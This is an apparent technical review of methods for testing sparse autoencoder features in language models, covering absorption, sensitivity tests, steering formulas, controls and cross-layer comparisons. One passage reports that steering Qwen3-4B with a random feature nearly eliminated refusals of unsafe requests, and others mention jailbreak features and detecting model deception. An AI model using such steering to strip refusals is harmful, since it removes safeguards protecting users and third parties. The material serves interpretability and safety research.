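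To measure hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 new features to a trained SAE, continued training, and measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones. They subtracted the movement along random directions as a baseline. Hedging was much worse in SAEs with 4,096 features or fewer, but still present at 65,536. Separately, they added a single feature, which came to fire on CSS style sheets linked in web pages. The old feature that changed most was one for "rel", an HTML attribute used to link such files.

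Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging. Their training requires small nested sets of features, say the first 128, to reconstruct the activations on their own. This keeps general features from developing gaps, but each small set is in effect a narrow SAE and so hedges more. Giving each set 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one worked better on sparse probing than a standard SAE or an ordinary matryoshka SAE, and still gave good absorption scores. *HiPACE* (2026) adds that claims of "reduced absorption" in matryoshka SAEs refer to whether features skip some members of a concept. This is the relevant property for a silent feature, but it is different from whether the dictionary contains a direction for the general concept.

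### A wrongly set L0

A wide SAE can also mix features if too few of them are allowed to fire. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained SAEs on artificial data with 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the features exactly. With an L0 of 5, every learned feature contained parts of others, while with an L0 of 18, many were still correct.

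An SAE can pass every reconstruction check and still have the wrong L0. At an L0 of 5, an SAE with mixed features had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for one built from the true features. When an SAE started with the correct features but a slightly low L0, training moved it away from those features.

They propose comparing SAEs by the average similarity between their decoder directions:

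$$c_{dec}=\frac{2}{h(h-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left|\cos(\mathbf{d}_i,\mathbf{d}_j)\right|$$

where $h$ is the number of features. Mixed features share components, so their directions overlap more. On the artificial data, this number was lowest at the correct L0, and in Gemma 2 2B the L0 it selected matched the best results on sparse probing. It needs only the decoder weights, so anyone with SAEs of the same width at several L0 values can calculate it without running the model.

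Chanin and Garriga-Alonso believe that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0. This would fit the spelling results in *A is for Absorption*, where sparse SAEs tended to have precise features that missed many words, and denser SAEs tended to have features that caught more words but were less precise. But the best L0 differed between letters: rare ones such as "z" did best at the lowest L0, while others did best at about 30 to 50. An L0 that suits the dictionary as a whole may therefore still be wrong for the concept under test, so it makes sense to rerun the texts where the feature failed to fire, using SAEs with two or three different L0 values.

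### The sensitivity test

Low recall on texts that fit a feature's label can come from a bad label or an unreliable feature. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, separate the two causes by testing the feature without a label. They collected 15 short excerpts on which a feature fired, ten of them from its strongest firings, and marked the tokens where it fired. GPT-4.1-mini then wrote ten new texts with the same properties as the excerpts. They defined the feature's sensitivity as the share of these new texts that activated it.

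Running this test alongside one based on the label distinguishes an overly broad label from an unreliable feature. If a feature fires on 40% of texts written to fit its label but on 95% of texts that resemble its own examples, the label is too broad and needs rewriting. If it fires on only 40% of both, the feature is unreliable, and the next step is to check for absorption or splitting.

The result depends on whether the new texts resemble the old ones. To check this, annotators compared each of 102 texts with a feature's original examples, using only features with automated interpretability scores of at least 0.9. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the feature "indistinguishable" from the originals, compared with 83% of genuine activating texts. They judged all 16 texts written for other features unrelated or only weakly related. At least one of the researchers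 was among the annotators, but the annotators didn't know which group a text came from.

Most features scored well on sensitivity, but a high interpretability score didn't guarantee this. In a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million features, 1,347 of the tested features had an interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. Each sensitivity estimate is rough because it uses only ten texts. A feature that fires on 80% of similar texts would score 0.5 or less about 3% of the time, but it would score 0.2 or less under once in 10,000 tries, so chance can't explain the 23.

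Short texts may explain some of the failures. About 30% of the generated texts had five or fewer tokens before the one that should have activated the feature, and failures were more common in those texts. Tian and colleagues suspect that this affected three of the eight features that scored zero despite high interpretability. Adding neutral text at the start would remove the problem. Like the earlier paraphrase tests, this test needs unrelated texts as a control.

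Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. It was higher in SAEs with a higher L0. Both patterns held after adjustment for how often features fire, and sensitivity fell with dictionary size in all seven SAE designs tested, including matryoshka SAEs. Absorption would produce the same patterns, but the test doesn't identify the cause.

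These averages leave out many features. Tian and colleagues excluded any feature that fired on fewer than 15 excerpts in 2 million tokens, or that stopped firing on more than 10% of its excerpts when they were shortened. The filters removed 51% of features at the smallest width and 79% at the largest. The decline remained when the researchers varied the cutoff for shortened excerpts, but the results provide little evidence about rare concepts or features that need a long context.

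If a feature has low sensitivity, a narrower SAE from the same collection is worth trying, provided it isn't so narrow that hedging becomes severe. The new feature, the old one with its neighbours, and a probe should all score the same fresh texts at the same false-alarm rate. If the probe detects many cases that the features miss, it is the better detector, and the features are useful mainly for studying the cases where they do fire.

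## Steering the feature, with controls

The tests so far check when a feature fires. Steering tests whether the feature changes what the model writes, but the result depends heavily on the steering formula, the steering strength and the comparison.

### Why a coefficient of 2 can mean almost anything

Researchers use "steering" for at least four operations. In the table, $f_i$ is the feature's current activation, $m_i$ its highest recorded activation and $\alpha$ the steering coefficient. The last two columns show how far each formula moves the activation when $\alpha$ is 2, for an invented feature with a maximum of 20 and a decoder direction of length 1.

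| Method | New activation | Push if the feature is at 8 | Push if it is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | $\mathbf{x}+\alpha\,\mathbf{d}_i$ | 2 | 2 |
| Scaled addition | $\mathbf{x}+\alpha\,m_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$ | 40 | 40 |
| Clamping | $\mathbf{x}+(\alpha\,m_i-f_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i$ | 32 | 40 |
| Multiplication | $\mathbf{x}+\alpha\,f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$ | 16 | 0 |

Templeton and colleagues clamped their Golden Gate Bridge feature, while Wang, Hu and colleagues added a scaled copy of the feature's direction in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025). In *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), Arad, Mueller and Belinkov scaled the steering by the highest activation of any feature on the same input, so their unit of steering strength changes from prompt to prompt. They also replaced the model's activation with the decoded result, which introduces the SAE's reconstruction error.

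Even when steering just adds a multiple of the feature's decoder direction, coefficients from different papers aren't directly comparable. Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, settled on a coefficient of 10 for MAIRA-2, a model that writes reports on chest X-rays. Its activations had an average length of about 22, so if the decoder directions have length 1, the added vector was about 45% as long as a typical activation. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, found that coefficients of 0.3 to 0.5 worked best for two Qwen3 models from Alibaba, and that much larger values destroyed the behaviour. We can't tell which team steered more strongly without the lengths of the Qwen directions and activations. Reporting the size of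 the change relative to the original activation, $\|\mathbf{x}'-\mathbf{x}\|/\|\mathbf{x}\|$, would solve this.

Ronge and colleagues describe their intervention in two ways. Their main text describes multiplying the feature's output, by adding to it the same output times the coefficient. Their appendix describes adding the feature's vector times the coefficient. The difference matters because multiplying an inactive feature changes nothing. Their results fit addition better. On the prompt "Photosynthesis is characterized by", steering a feature for phrases such as "would have" filled the continuation with hypothetical statements, and steering a feature for lists turned it into a labelled list, though neither feature has an obvious reason to be active on that prompt. Anyone repeating the experiment can settle this by printing the activation before and after the intervention, which also reveals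 steering code that never ran.

### Running the sweep

The first check, on the unmodified model, should have shown that the prompts leave room for the intended effect. In the radiology study, for example, Bouzid and colleagues note that trying to add pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) to a report that already describes it on both sides should change nothing.

The experimenter then steers in both directions, from strengths too weak to have an effect up to strengths that make the text incoherent. Repeatedly doubling the coefficient finds the rough range, but the useful range can be narrow enough to need much smaller steps. The strength should be chosen on different prompts from those used to measure the effect. Wang et al. tried six strengths per feature, chose the best one on five instructions and measured its effect on five others. He et al. chose their range for the Qwen models from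 sweeps on the same three datasets as their main results, so those results may be slightly inflated.

Each strength needs separate scores for the intended effect, the quality of the text and any other changes. AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, has a language model rate from 0 to 2 whether an answer contains the concept ($C$), follows the instruction ($I$) and is fluent ($F$). It combines the ratings with a harmonic mean:

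$$\text{steering score}=\frac{3}{\frac{1}{C}+\frac{1}{I}+\frac{1}{F}}$$

A zero on any rating makes the whole score zero. This is reasonable when ranking methods, but it gives a perfect answer that never mentions the concept the same score as gibberish that repeats it. Those are opposite results for a diagnosis, and only the separate ratings distinguish them.

Measuring quality alone is also inadequate. An Anthropic study of 29 features found a "sweet spot" of steering coefficients, from −5 to 5, that barely lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test. Ronge and colleagues object that a feature with no influence on the model wouldn't lower the score either.

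### Choosing the controls

A steered text differs from an unsteered one for many reasons besides the feature's meaning. Five controls help to separate them:

- Random directions with the same relative push show what any disturbance of that size does. They should vary in the same directions as real activations do, as in Lee and Heimersheim's baseline.
- Randomly chosen live features, meaning features that fire on ordinary text, are a stricter comparison because their directions mean something to the model.
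- A neighbouring feature, with a similar label or decoder direction, shows how specific the effect is.
- A prompt that asks for the effect in words shows whether the model can produce it and whether the grader notices.
- A feature that is known to steer, run through the same code at the same layer, shows whether the intervention works.

One random feature isn't enough as a control. If the target has a larger effect than each of 20 random features, the chance of that happening by luck is 1 in 21, or about 5%. This assumes the experimenter picked the target before seeing any steering results. If the target was the best of 30 candidates, each control should be the best of 30 random features.

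The refusal experiment by He and colleagues shows why these details matter. They looked for features active during one example refusal, tried the candidates and kept the most effective one. They then measured how often Qwen3-4B refused safe and unsafe requests, with and without steering. The requests came from XSTest, a public set, and from a mixed set that combines several other sources.

| Requests | No steering | Random feature | Refusal feature |
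|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, safe | 3.2% | 3.1% | 51.6% |
| XSTest, unsafe | 68.5% | 2.3% | 95.0% |
| Mixed set, safe | 0.8% | 4.3% | 28.5% |
| Mixed set, unsafe | 76.0% | 1.2% | 93.0% |

The refusal feature raised refusals everywhere, as intended, while the random feature nearly eliminated refusals of unsafe requests. The researchers conclude that the choice of feature is critical. That is fair for raising refusals, since the random feature had the opposite effect. But if they had been looking for a feature that turns refusals off, the random one would have seemed to work very well.

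The random feature may have made the model's output incoherent. An answer counted as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", so gibberish counted as compliance. In the refusal feature's sweep, the refusal rate on unsafe requests rose to a peak and then fell to nearly zero at higher strengths, which supports this explanation. Reading a few dozen of the outputs would show whether it is right. If they are fluent answers to harmful requests, then refusal in this model is so fragile that steering with a random feature can remove it, which would be a finding about the model.

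With all the controls in place, the common patterns point to different faults:

| Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The intended effect appears in fluent text and exceeds every random control | The feature influences the output as labelled |
| A different effect appears consistently | The label is wrong, or describes the trigger and misses the effect |
| Nothing happens until the text breaks, but the known feature works | The feature has little influence on this behaviour |
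| Nothing happens, and the known feature fails too | The intervention is faulty |
| Random pushes cause the same change | The change comes from the disturbance or the scoring |
| A neighbouring feature works as well | The SAE has split the concept, or the label is too specific |
| Other topics change along with the intended one | The feature mixes concepts, or the topics go together in the training data |
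| Even a prompt can't produce the effect | The model lacks the behaviour, or the grader misses it |

### Why a correctly labelled feature may not steer

Arad and colleagues distinguish input features, which respond to certain tokens in the text, from output features, which make certain tokens more likely to come next. To find the tokens a feature promotes, they use the logit lens, which multiplies the feature's decoder direction by the matrix the model uses to turn its final activations into next-token scores. They keep the 20 highest-scoring tokens.

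The input score is the share of the tokens on which the feature fires most strongly that are among those 20. For the output score, they steer the feature hard on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find which of the 20 tokens now ranks highest among the model's predictions. If that token has rank $r$ and probability $p$, and the vocabulary has $|V|$ tokens, then

$$P=\left(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\right)p,\qquad S_{out}=P_{steered}-P_{unsteered}$$

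The vocabulary is so large that the bracketed term is close to 1 for any token with non-negligible probability. The score is therefore roughly the probability that the steered model assigns to the word the feature most promotes.

Two features of Gemma 2 2B show that what a feature fires on can differ from what it promotes. One in layer 8 fires on the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The label "the word primary" would therefore correctly describe when the feature fires but predict the wrong steering effect. A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. It promotes the word "hair", and moderate steering produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. A label based on the tokens it fires on might not mention hair.

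Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models. Most features had a high value for one of the two scores or neither, and high output scores were mainly in later layers. To test whether the output score predicts steering, they counted how many of a feature's 20 tokens appeared in short steered texts. The average was 0.5–0.6 across all features and 1.1–1.4 for features with output scores above 0.9. Random subsets of the same size showed no such increase. This test is partly circular because both measures increase when a feature produces the same 20 tokens.

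Their AxBench results are better evidence because a separate language model graded the answers. In layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average from 0.293 to 0.546. In layer 31, it rose from 0.387 to 0.470. These are gains of 86% and 21% over the paper's own unfiltered runs. Its headline claim of a two- to threefold improvement uses AxBench's older, lower SAE scores as the baseline. Filtering also drops the concepts whose features steer badly, which inflates the average relative to methods that must handle every concept. Plain prompting still did better, scoring about 1.07 for both layers.

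A low output score doesn't prove that a feature has no effect. At medium strength, the "primary" feature changed a sentence about a woman in black clothes into one about a teacher. Arad and colleagues classify this as no steering effect, although a teacher fits "primary school" well. The score only detects a feature's influence on the words it promotes most, so one should read the steered texts before discarding the feature.

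### What else changes

Steering MAIRA-2 is a demanding test of off-target effects because an extra finding in a medical report is easy to notice and could do harm. Bouzid and colleagues steered features whose labels had scored well on detection, and generated reports for 7,906 X-ray studies with and without steering. A language model gave on-target and off-target changes separate scores from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted any score above 0.1 as a change.

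Even the best feature on this measure produced on-target changes without off-target ones in only 11.3% of reports. A feature for pleural effusion produced both kinds of change in 27.4% of reports. At least three features caused off-target changes in more than half of the reports and almost no on-target changes. Steering one of these, labelled as immediate notification of findings by telephone, added a collapsed lung and fluid on the other side of the chest to one report. Across all features, steering changed nothing in about 35% of cases.

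Some of the off-target changes are only weak evidence against the feature. When the original report contained little more than "no significant interval change" and the steered one was detailed, the judge counted the added detail as off-target. Some findings also occur together in real patients, such as pleural effusion and partial lung collapse. Steering the same studies with random pushes of the same size would give a baseline for both problems. A fair measure of a feature's side effects would count only the off-target changes in excess of that baseline.

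The same baseline would help to explain why features with large on-target effects when steered upwards also had large ones when steered downwards, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across 67 features. Bouzid and colleagues take this as a sign that the features act roughly linearly well below the level at which they normally fire. But the judge scored the amount of change, so a topic that almost any disturbance alters would score high in both directions.

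### The steering cases in Llama 3.1 8B

Ronge and colleagues report several clear successes. Steering the layer 18 feature for mentions of coffee with a strength of 2 changed the completion of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee. A strength of −2 removed coffee from a sentence about a product grown in Brazil. Steering a feature for regret and sadness with a strength of 10 produced a melancholy story after "The best thing that ever happened to me was". This last result is good evidence because the prompt strongly favours a happy answer.

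Steering also supports the corrected label for the layer 29 feature that fires on "coff". Given a sentence about people lowering something at a funeral, the unsteered model wrote about a coffin, while the model steered at −20 used words such as "casket". The word disappeared but the meaning stayed, which we would expect if the feature represents the letters, but not if it represents coffee. However, this result comes from only one pair of texts.

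The tennis case is less clear. The model completed "My favorite sport is" with baseball without steering, soccer at a coefficient of 1 and tennis at 2. Ronge and colleagues suggest that the label may be inadequate or that steering may take an indirect route. Sampling could also explain the result, because they generated only one continuation per setting, with a fixed random seed. Suppose a simple sampler draws 0.35, then goes down a list of sports, adding their probabilities, and picks the sport that brings the total above 0.35. If the list begins with baseball at 0.40 and soccer at 0.25, the model writes "baseball". Steering then raises tennis, which is further down the list, from 0.05 to 0.20, and every other sport shrinks in proportion. Baseball is now at 0.34, so the same draw gives "soccer", although the feature promoted only tennis.

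The experimenter can easily check this without generating any text by recording the probability of "tennis" as the next word at each coefficient. If that probability rises smoothly as the coefficient goes from 0 to 2, the label and the feature are fine and the detour came from sampling. If the probability of "soccer" rises faster than that of other sports at a coefficient of 1, the feature has a broader effect than its label.

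With a feature for the health effects of coffee steered at strength 5, the model named coffee as the favourite drink. At 6 and 8, the answer began with "a simple cup of hot tea" and mentioned coffee only later, and at 8 the grammar began to fail. Ronge and colleagues see the tea as a first sign of the model breaking. The feature may also promote hot drinks or health advice in general, since tea is hardly a random error. Steering it on prompts about sleep or blood pressure would help to distinguish these explanations. A sweep that jumped from 5 to 10 would have missed the switch to tea.

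Steering with the pigeon feature did not make the model name a pigeon. The feature's label is "references to pigeons and airborne topics", and it fires on "Racing Pigeon". When asked for an example of a bird, the unsteered model named a hummingbird, and the steered model named the American Robin at coefficients of 2, 5 and 10. The robin may have been the model's second most likely answer, which any small perturbation could have produced. Steering with a few random features would test this. The coefficients may also have been too low, since other features in the same study needed 15 or 20. If stronger steering still gives robins in fluent text, and "pigeon" never becomes more likely, the label describes what activates the feature but not its effect on the output.

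Features with the same label can also affect the output differently when steered. Ronge and colleagues found this with three features labelled "references to coffee", in layers 6, 19 and 29. One of them is the "coff" feature, so a bad label explains at least part of the difference.

### Choosing a feature that will steer

Wang and colleagues found that SAEs with more interpretable features were only somewhat more likely to be better for steering. They compared the average automated interpretability scores and average steering scores of 90 SAEs on three models, covering five designs and six levels of sparsity. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.298, where 1 means they agree on every pair and 0 means they agree on half. The more interpretable SAE of a pair was therefore also better at steering about 65% of the time. These scores are averages over whole SAEs, so they don't show how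 well an individual feature's label score predicts its steering.

They also propose choosing features by how much they change the model's confidence. For the $k$ most likely next tokens, with probabilities $p_j$, they compute

$$C_k=-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log p_j$$

with and without steering, and prefer the features with the largest difference in either direction. On Gemma 2 2B, the average steering score was 0.133 without selection, 0.233 when they selected by Arad and colleagues' output score and 0.328 with their own method. The corresponding scores on Gemma 2 9B were 0.142, 0.255 and 0.289. The maximum is 2, so even the selected features steered poorly. The confidence measure also ignores which words become more likely, and a feature that wrecks the text can do well on it. It is therefore useful for finding influential features but says nothing about their labels.

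Wang and colleagues report that the link between interpretability and steering disappears after selection, with a tau of −0.069. But this tau relates interpretability to the percentage improvement from selection. An SAE that already steers well has less room for a large percentage gain, so the result doesn't show that interpretability is irrelevant among the best steering features.

Sometimes no single feature steers the model because the SAE has split the concept across several features. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) studied methods that rank features by how differently they fire on two sets of texts and steer with the top 100 or more. They kept the top 50 and replaced the next 50 with random picks from ranks 51 to 150, repeating this 32 times. Some of the random sets steered better than the original top 100, though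 the best of 32 noisy results would often do so by luck.

Their own method is more informative. It adds to the highest-ranked features those with the most similar decoder directions, and gives less similar features less weight. This raised the success rate in all 24 combinations of model, task and ranking method, by 0.02 to 4.5 percentage points. When a correctly labelled feature steers weakly, adding its nearest neighbours is easy to try, but these gains are too small to suggest that splitting explains most failures.

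### When the model recovers

A steering effect can also fade because the model corrects itself. It may begin its answer on the steered topic, break off, and return to the user's question while the steering is still running. This can happen even when the label, feature and intervention are all sound, because the model's earlier output is part of its input, which lets it correct an answer that has gone off topic.

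If a steered answer starts off topic and then returns to the question, a single score for the whole answer would make the steering look weak. Scoring the answer in sections shows whether a strong effect came first and then disappeared. The experimenter should also confirm that steering continued throughout the answer, because code that steers only the prompt's tokens can produce the same decline. If steering was constant, the experimenter can give the unsteered model the off-topic beginning and let it continue. If it also returns to the question, reading the text is enough to cause the recovery. Raising the coefficient until the recovery stops is a poor remedy, since the recovery may stop only because the text has become incoherent.

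### Does successful steering prove the label?

A strong steering effect doesn't confirm a feature's label, because a label normally describes when the feature fires, and steering forces the feature on whether or not its usual trigger is present. Lin and colleagues re-examined 21 jailbreak features and found that steering with them made the model much more resistant to attacks, although the features only marked the start of the input. Someone who had labelled them "harmful request" would have had an impressive steering result to support a wrong label.

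Successful steering also doesn't show that the model uses the feature that way without intervention, since experimenters often push the feature far beyond its natural range. A better test is to set the feature to zero on texts where it fires and see whether the behaviour weakens. This test needs the same random controls, and a small effect may just mean that other features carry the same information.

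Ronge and colleagues adopt a standard from the philosopher Freiesleben, under which part of a model represents a concept if it responds to instances of the concept and changing it alters the concept's role in the output. A label that passes both the firing tests and a controlled steering test meets this standard for the texts tested. Steering adds the most evidence when the experimenter chooses prompts for which rival labels imply different results, such as the funeral sentence for "coffee" and "coff".

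Ronge and colleagues also argue that safety researchers should focus less on what a feature represents and more on whether its effects are predictable, much as regulators approve drugs on evidence from patients without a full account of the mechanism. That makes sense for controlling a model's output, because researchers can relabel a feature by its effect and use it. But a feature can make a model write deceptively when steered and still not activate when the model deceives on its own, so this approach doesn't help with detecting deception.

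## Comparing layers, model sizes and checkpoints

Repeating a failed test at other layers, model sizes and checkpoints helps to locate the fault, because some faults are local and others affect every run. If a "coffee" feature at layer 29 fires on coffins but the best coffee features at other layers don't, the fault lies in that dictionary or in the choice of layer. If the test fails at every layer and in every model size, the cause is more likely something all the runs share: the labelling, the method of selecting features, or the evaluation. If the test fails in a weak checkpoint but succeeds in a stronger one, the weak model probably lacks the concept or the behaviour.

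A concept that none of the models has will also fail everywhere, so the probe and the behaviour count still come first. Tests at neighbouring layers are far from independent, because each layer only adds an update to the running total. The vector leaving layer 18 is mostly the vector that entered it, so three failures at layers 17, 18 and 19 are weaker evidence than three failures spread across the model.

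### What has to match

Comparing layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B with layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B mixes a difference in size with a difference in relative depth, which is the layer's number divided by the number of layers in the model. The 2B model has 26 layers and the 9B model has 42, so layer 20 is 77% of the way through the smaller model but only 48% of the way through the larger one. This difference matters because the last layers mostly prepare the next word, and Arad and colleagues found high output scores mainly in later layers.

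Dictionary width and L0 should match too, because wider and sparser SAEs have more absorption. However, SAEs of equal width can differ in width relative to the model's activations. An SAE with 16,384 features has about seven features per activation dimension in Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, but fewer than five in Gemma 2 9B, which has 3,584. If a result changes with model size, repeating it with a wider SAE on the larger model shows whether relative width was responsible.

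A comparison of two models should use the same texts for both, put in each model's own prompt format. If the comparison involves steering, both models should also show the behaviour about equally often beforehand, so that its frequency can rise or fall by about the same amount in each.

Steering strength needs to match relative to the length of the activation, which usually grows in later layers.

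### Matching features by behaviour

Matching labels is a poor way to find the same feature in two SAEs. Ronge and colleagues note that nothing ensures continuity between one layer's SAE features and the next layer's. Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *ScopeSAE* that separately trained dictionaries typically lack a common coordinate system. Even two SAEs that differ only in their random starting values learn partly different features.

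The most general method is to run both SAEs on the same text and correlate their activations. If $a_t$ and $b_t$ are the activations of two features on token $t$, and $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are their averages, the correlation is

$$r=\frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(b_t-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2\,\sum_t (b_t-\bar b)^2}}$$

The experimenter computes $r$ between the target and every feature in the other dictionary and picks the feature with the highest $r$. The experimenter then searches in the opposite direction to check whether the target is also that feature's best match. This works across layers and model sizes, as long as the models split text into the same tokens.

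The text should be long enough for the target to fire at least a few hundred times, and the calculation should leave out the start-of-text token. With that token included, two unrelated features that both reach 100 on it and rarely fire above 5 elsewhere would have a correlation close to 1.

Feature splitting lowers the correlation between matching features even when nothing is wrong. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in their smallest SAE, two in the next and eleven in the largest. If a rare feature always fires at the same strength and splits into $k$ parts that divide its tokens equally, each part's correlation with the original feature is about $1/\sqrt{k}$, which is 0.71 for two parts and 0.30 for eleven. When the best match is weak, it helps to add up the activations of the best few candidates and correlate the sum with the target.

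Decoder similarity, the cosine between two decoder directions, can be computed without running any text through a model. It is only reliable for two SAEs trained on activations from the same point in the same model. In distant layers, the same concept may have a different direction, and in models of different sizes, the vectors usually have different numbers of entries, so their cosine can't be computed.

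The cosine also needs a baseline. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine between each refusal-related feature they studied in Gemma 2 2B and the closest other feature in the same dictionary. It averaged 0.39 with 16,384 features and 0.55 with 65,536. A cosine of 0.5 between features from two dictionaries may therefore mean only that the features are related.

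A crosscoder avoids the matching step. It is an SAE trained on several layers, or on two checkpoints, at once. Each feature $i$ has a single activation $f_i$, computed from all the inputs, but a separate decoder direction for each layer or checkpoint $l$:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}^{(l)}=\mathbf{b}^{(l)}+\sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i^{(l)}$$

If $\mathbf{d}_i^{(l)}$ has almost no length at some layer, the crosscoder doesn't use the feature there. Minder and colleagues found that the usual sparsity penalty can make a concept shared by both checkpoints look exclusive to the fine-tuned one. Ronge and colleagues add that even with a crosscoder, two separate features can have the same label but behave differently.

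### Three features labelled "references to coffee"

Ronge and colleagues list over 150 features in Llama 3.1 8B whose labels mention coffee. Three of them, in layers 6, 19 and 29, share the label "references to coffee". On a paragraph about a café, the features in layers 6 and 19 fired on and around the coffee terms, but the one in layer 29, the "coff" feature, didn't. The researchers then steered each feature on the prompt "My favorite drink is".

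| Coefficient | Layer 6 | Layer 19 | Layer 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Margarita, then coffee in the morning | Margarita | Margarita |
| 5 | Broken text full of "coffee" | Coffee | Margarita |
| 10 | Broken text | Coffee | Coffee |
| 20 | Broken text | Coffee, slightly odd text | Coffee |
| 30 | Broken text | Broken text | Coffee |
| 50 | Broken text | Broken text | Broken text |

Each of the three features brings up coffee at some coefficient, and the coefficient needed rises with depth. At a coefficient of 5, one feature ruins the text, another works and the third does nothing, but this doesn't show that their shared label is wrong. Longer activations in later layers would produce the same pattern, because they make a given coefficient a weaker push. Repeating the sweep with pushes of, say, 5%, 10% and 20% of the activation's length would show how much difference remains. The layer 6 sweep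 also skipped the coefficients between 2 and 5, which may include a usable range.

The high coefficient that the layer 29 feature needs is therefore not further evidence against its label. The broken text at a coefficient of 50 does fit the corrected label, because it repeats the fragment "Coffe".

In the full list, features in layers 7, 18 and 23 also share the same label, "mentions of coffee and related terms". The layer 18 feature is the one that did well in the earlier firing and steering tests. Comparing it with the other two would be a better test of whether features with the same label are equivalent, because those tests already supported its label.

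### Reasoning features across layers and sizes

Ma and colleagues ran their token-injection test at three layers in each of two Gemma 3 models, and halfway through two Gemma 2 models. The table shows the percentage of candidate features that survived. A feature survived if inserting its top tokens into ordinary text had a negligible effect on its activation. All these SAEs have 16,384 features.

| Model | Layer | Relative depth | Survivors, mathematics | Survivors, general questions |
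|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 13 of 26 | 50% | 44% | 57% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21 of 42 | 50% | 54% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17 of 34 | 50% | 10% | 21% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 22 of 34 | 65% | 10% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 27 of 34 | 79% | 11% | 28% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 17 of 48 | 35% | 21% | 17% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 22 of 48 | 46% | 55% | 44% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 27 of 48 | 56% | 25% | 36% |

The 12B model does far better than the 4B model on the mathematics data at the same three layer numbers, but those layers are in the second half of the 4B model and the middle of the 12B model. The closest match in relative depth is layer 17 of the 4B model, which falls between layers 22 and 27 of the 12B model. The 12B model still does better there, with 55% and 25% against 10%, so depth alone doesn't explain the gap.

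Model size isn't a good general explanation either. The two Gemma 2 models were tested at exactly the same relative depth, and their results are close. The 10-point difference on mathematics could easily be chance, since only 78 features qualified as candidates in the 9B model. Gemma 2 2B, the smallest of the four, had more than four times the survival rate of Gemma 3 4B on mathematics at the same depth. The SAEs for the two generations come from different collections, so the next things to check are their training and sparsity, which one could do by varying the L0 while keeping the model and layer fixed.

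On mathematics, layer 22 of the 12B model has more than twice the survival rate of layers 17 and 27. A result confined to one layer may come from the particular SAE used there, and a second SAE for the same layer would test this.

No feature passed the later search for counterexamples at any layer or model size. This points to a cause that all the runs share. It may be the search itself, which could be rejecting good features, or the way candidates were selected. In the Gemma 3 models, the lists of 100 candidates from the two reasoning collections had only 11 to 32 features in common. Random lists would share fewer than one on average, so chance doesn't explain the overlap, but features for reasoning in general should have appeared on both lists far more often.

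A model too weak to reason is a less likely cause. Ma and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B and its version that learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1. On mathematics, survival was 17% in the original and 23% in the reasoning model. On general questions, it was 33% in the original and 41% in the reasoning model. Both differences could be due to chance, but the layer, the SAE's width and its training text also differed between the two, which could hide a real effect of the checkpoint.

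The steering experiment covers only layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, at one strength. With one of the three features, accuracy on GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, fell from 37.9% to 13.6%. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. This result would count against the feature only if steering also failed at other layers and lower strengths.

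### Steerable features across layers and sizes

Khan and colleagues measured how strongly a feature must be steered to produce a fixed effect. They picked features that fired more often on safety-related prompts than on neutral text and that changed the model's output at least slightly. They raised the steering coefficient in eight steps from 0.25 to 20 and recorded the first step at which refusals rose by 10 percentage points on 100 prompts. In the table, "unsteerable" means that no step produced this increase.

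| Model | Layer | Relative depth | SAE width | Unsteerable | Mean coefficient for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 20 of 26 | 77% | 16,384 | 12 of 100 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 20 of 26 | 77% | 65,536 | 11 of 100 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 22 of 26 | 85% | 16,384 | 27 of 100 | 3.84 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 20 of 42 | 48% | 16,384 | 2 of 75 | 4.25 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 36 of 42 | 86% | 16,384 | 46 of 100 | 4.83 |

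Khan and colleagues compare the two models at layer 20 and suggest that refusal features in the larger model respond more readily to steering. At nearly equal relative depth, the larger model does worse, with 46% unsteerable in the 9B model and 27% in the 2B model. The difference in relative depth could therefore explain the larger model's entire advantage at layer 20. Testing the 2B model at layer 12 or 13 and the 9B model at layer 32 would provide the missing comparisons.

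At layer 20, which model steers more easily depends on the measure. The 9B model has fewer unsteerable features than the 2B model, but its steerable features need a higher coefficient on average. The two rows for layer 20 of the 2B model are a cleaner comparison because the model and layer are the same. Quadrupling the SAE's width there made almost no difference.

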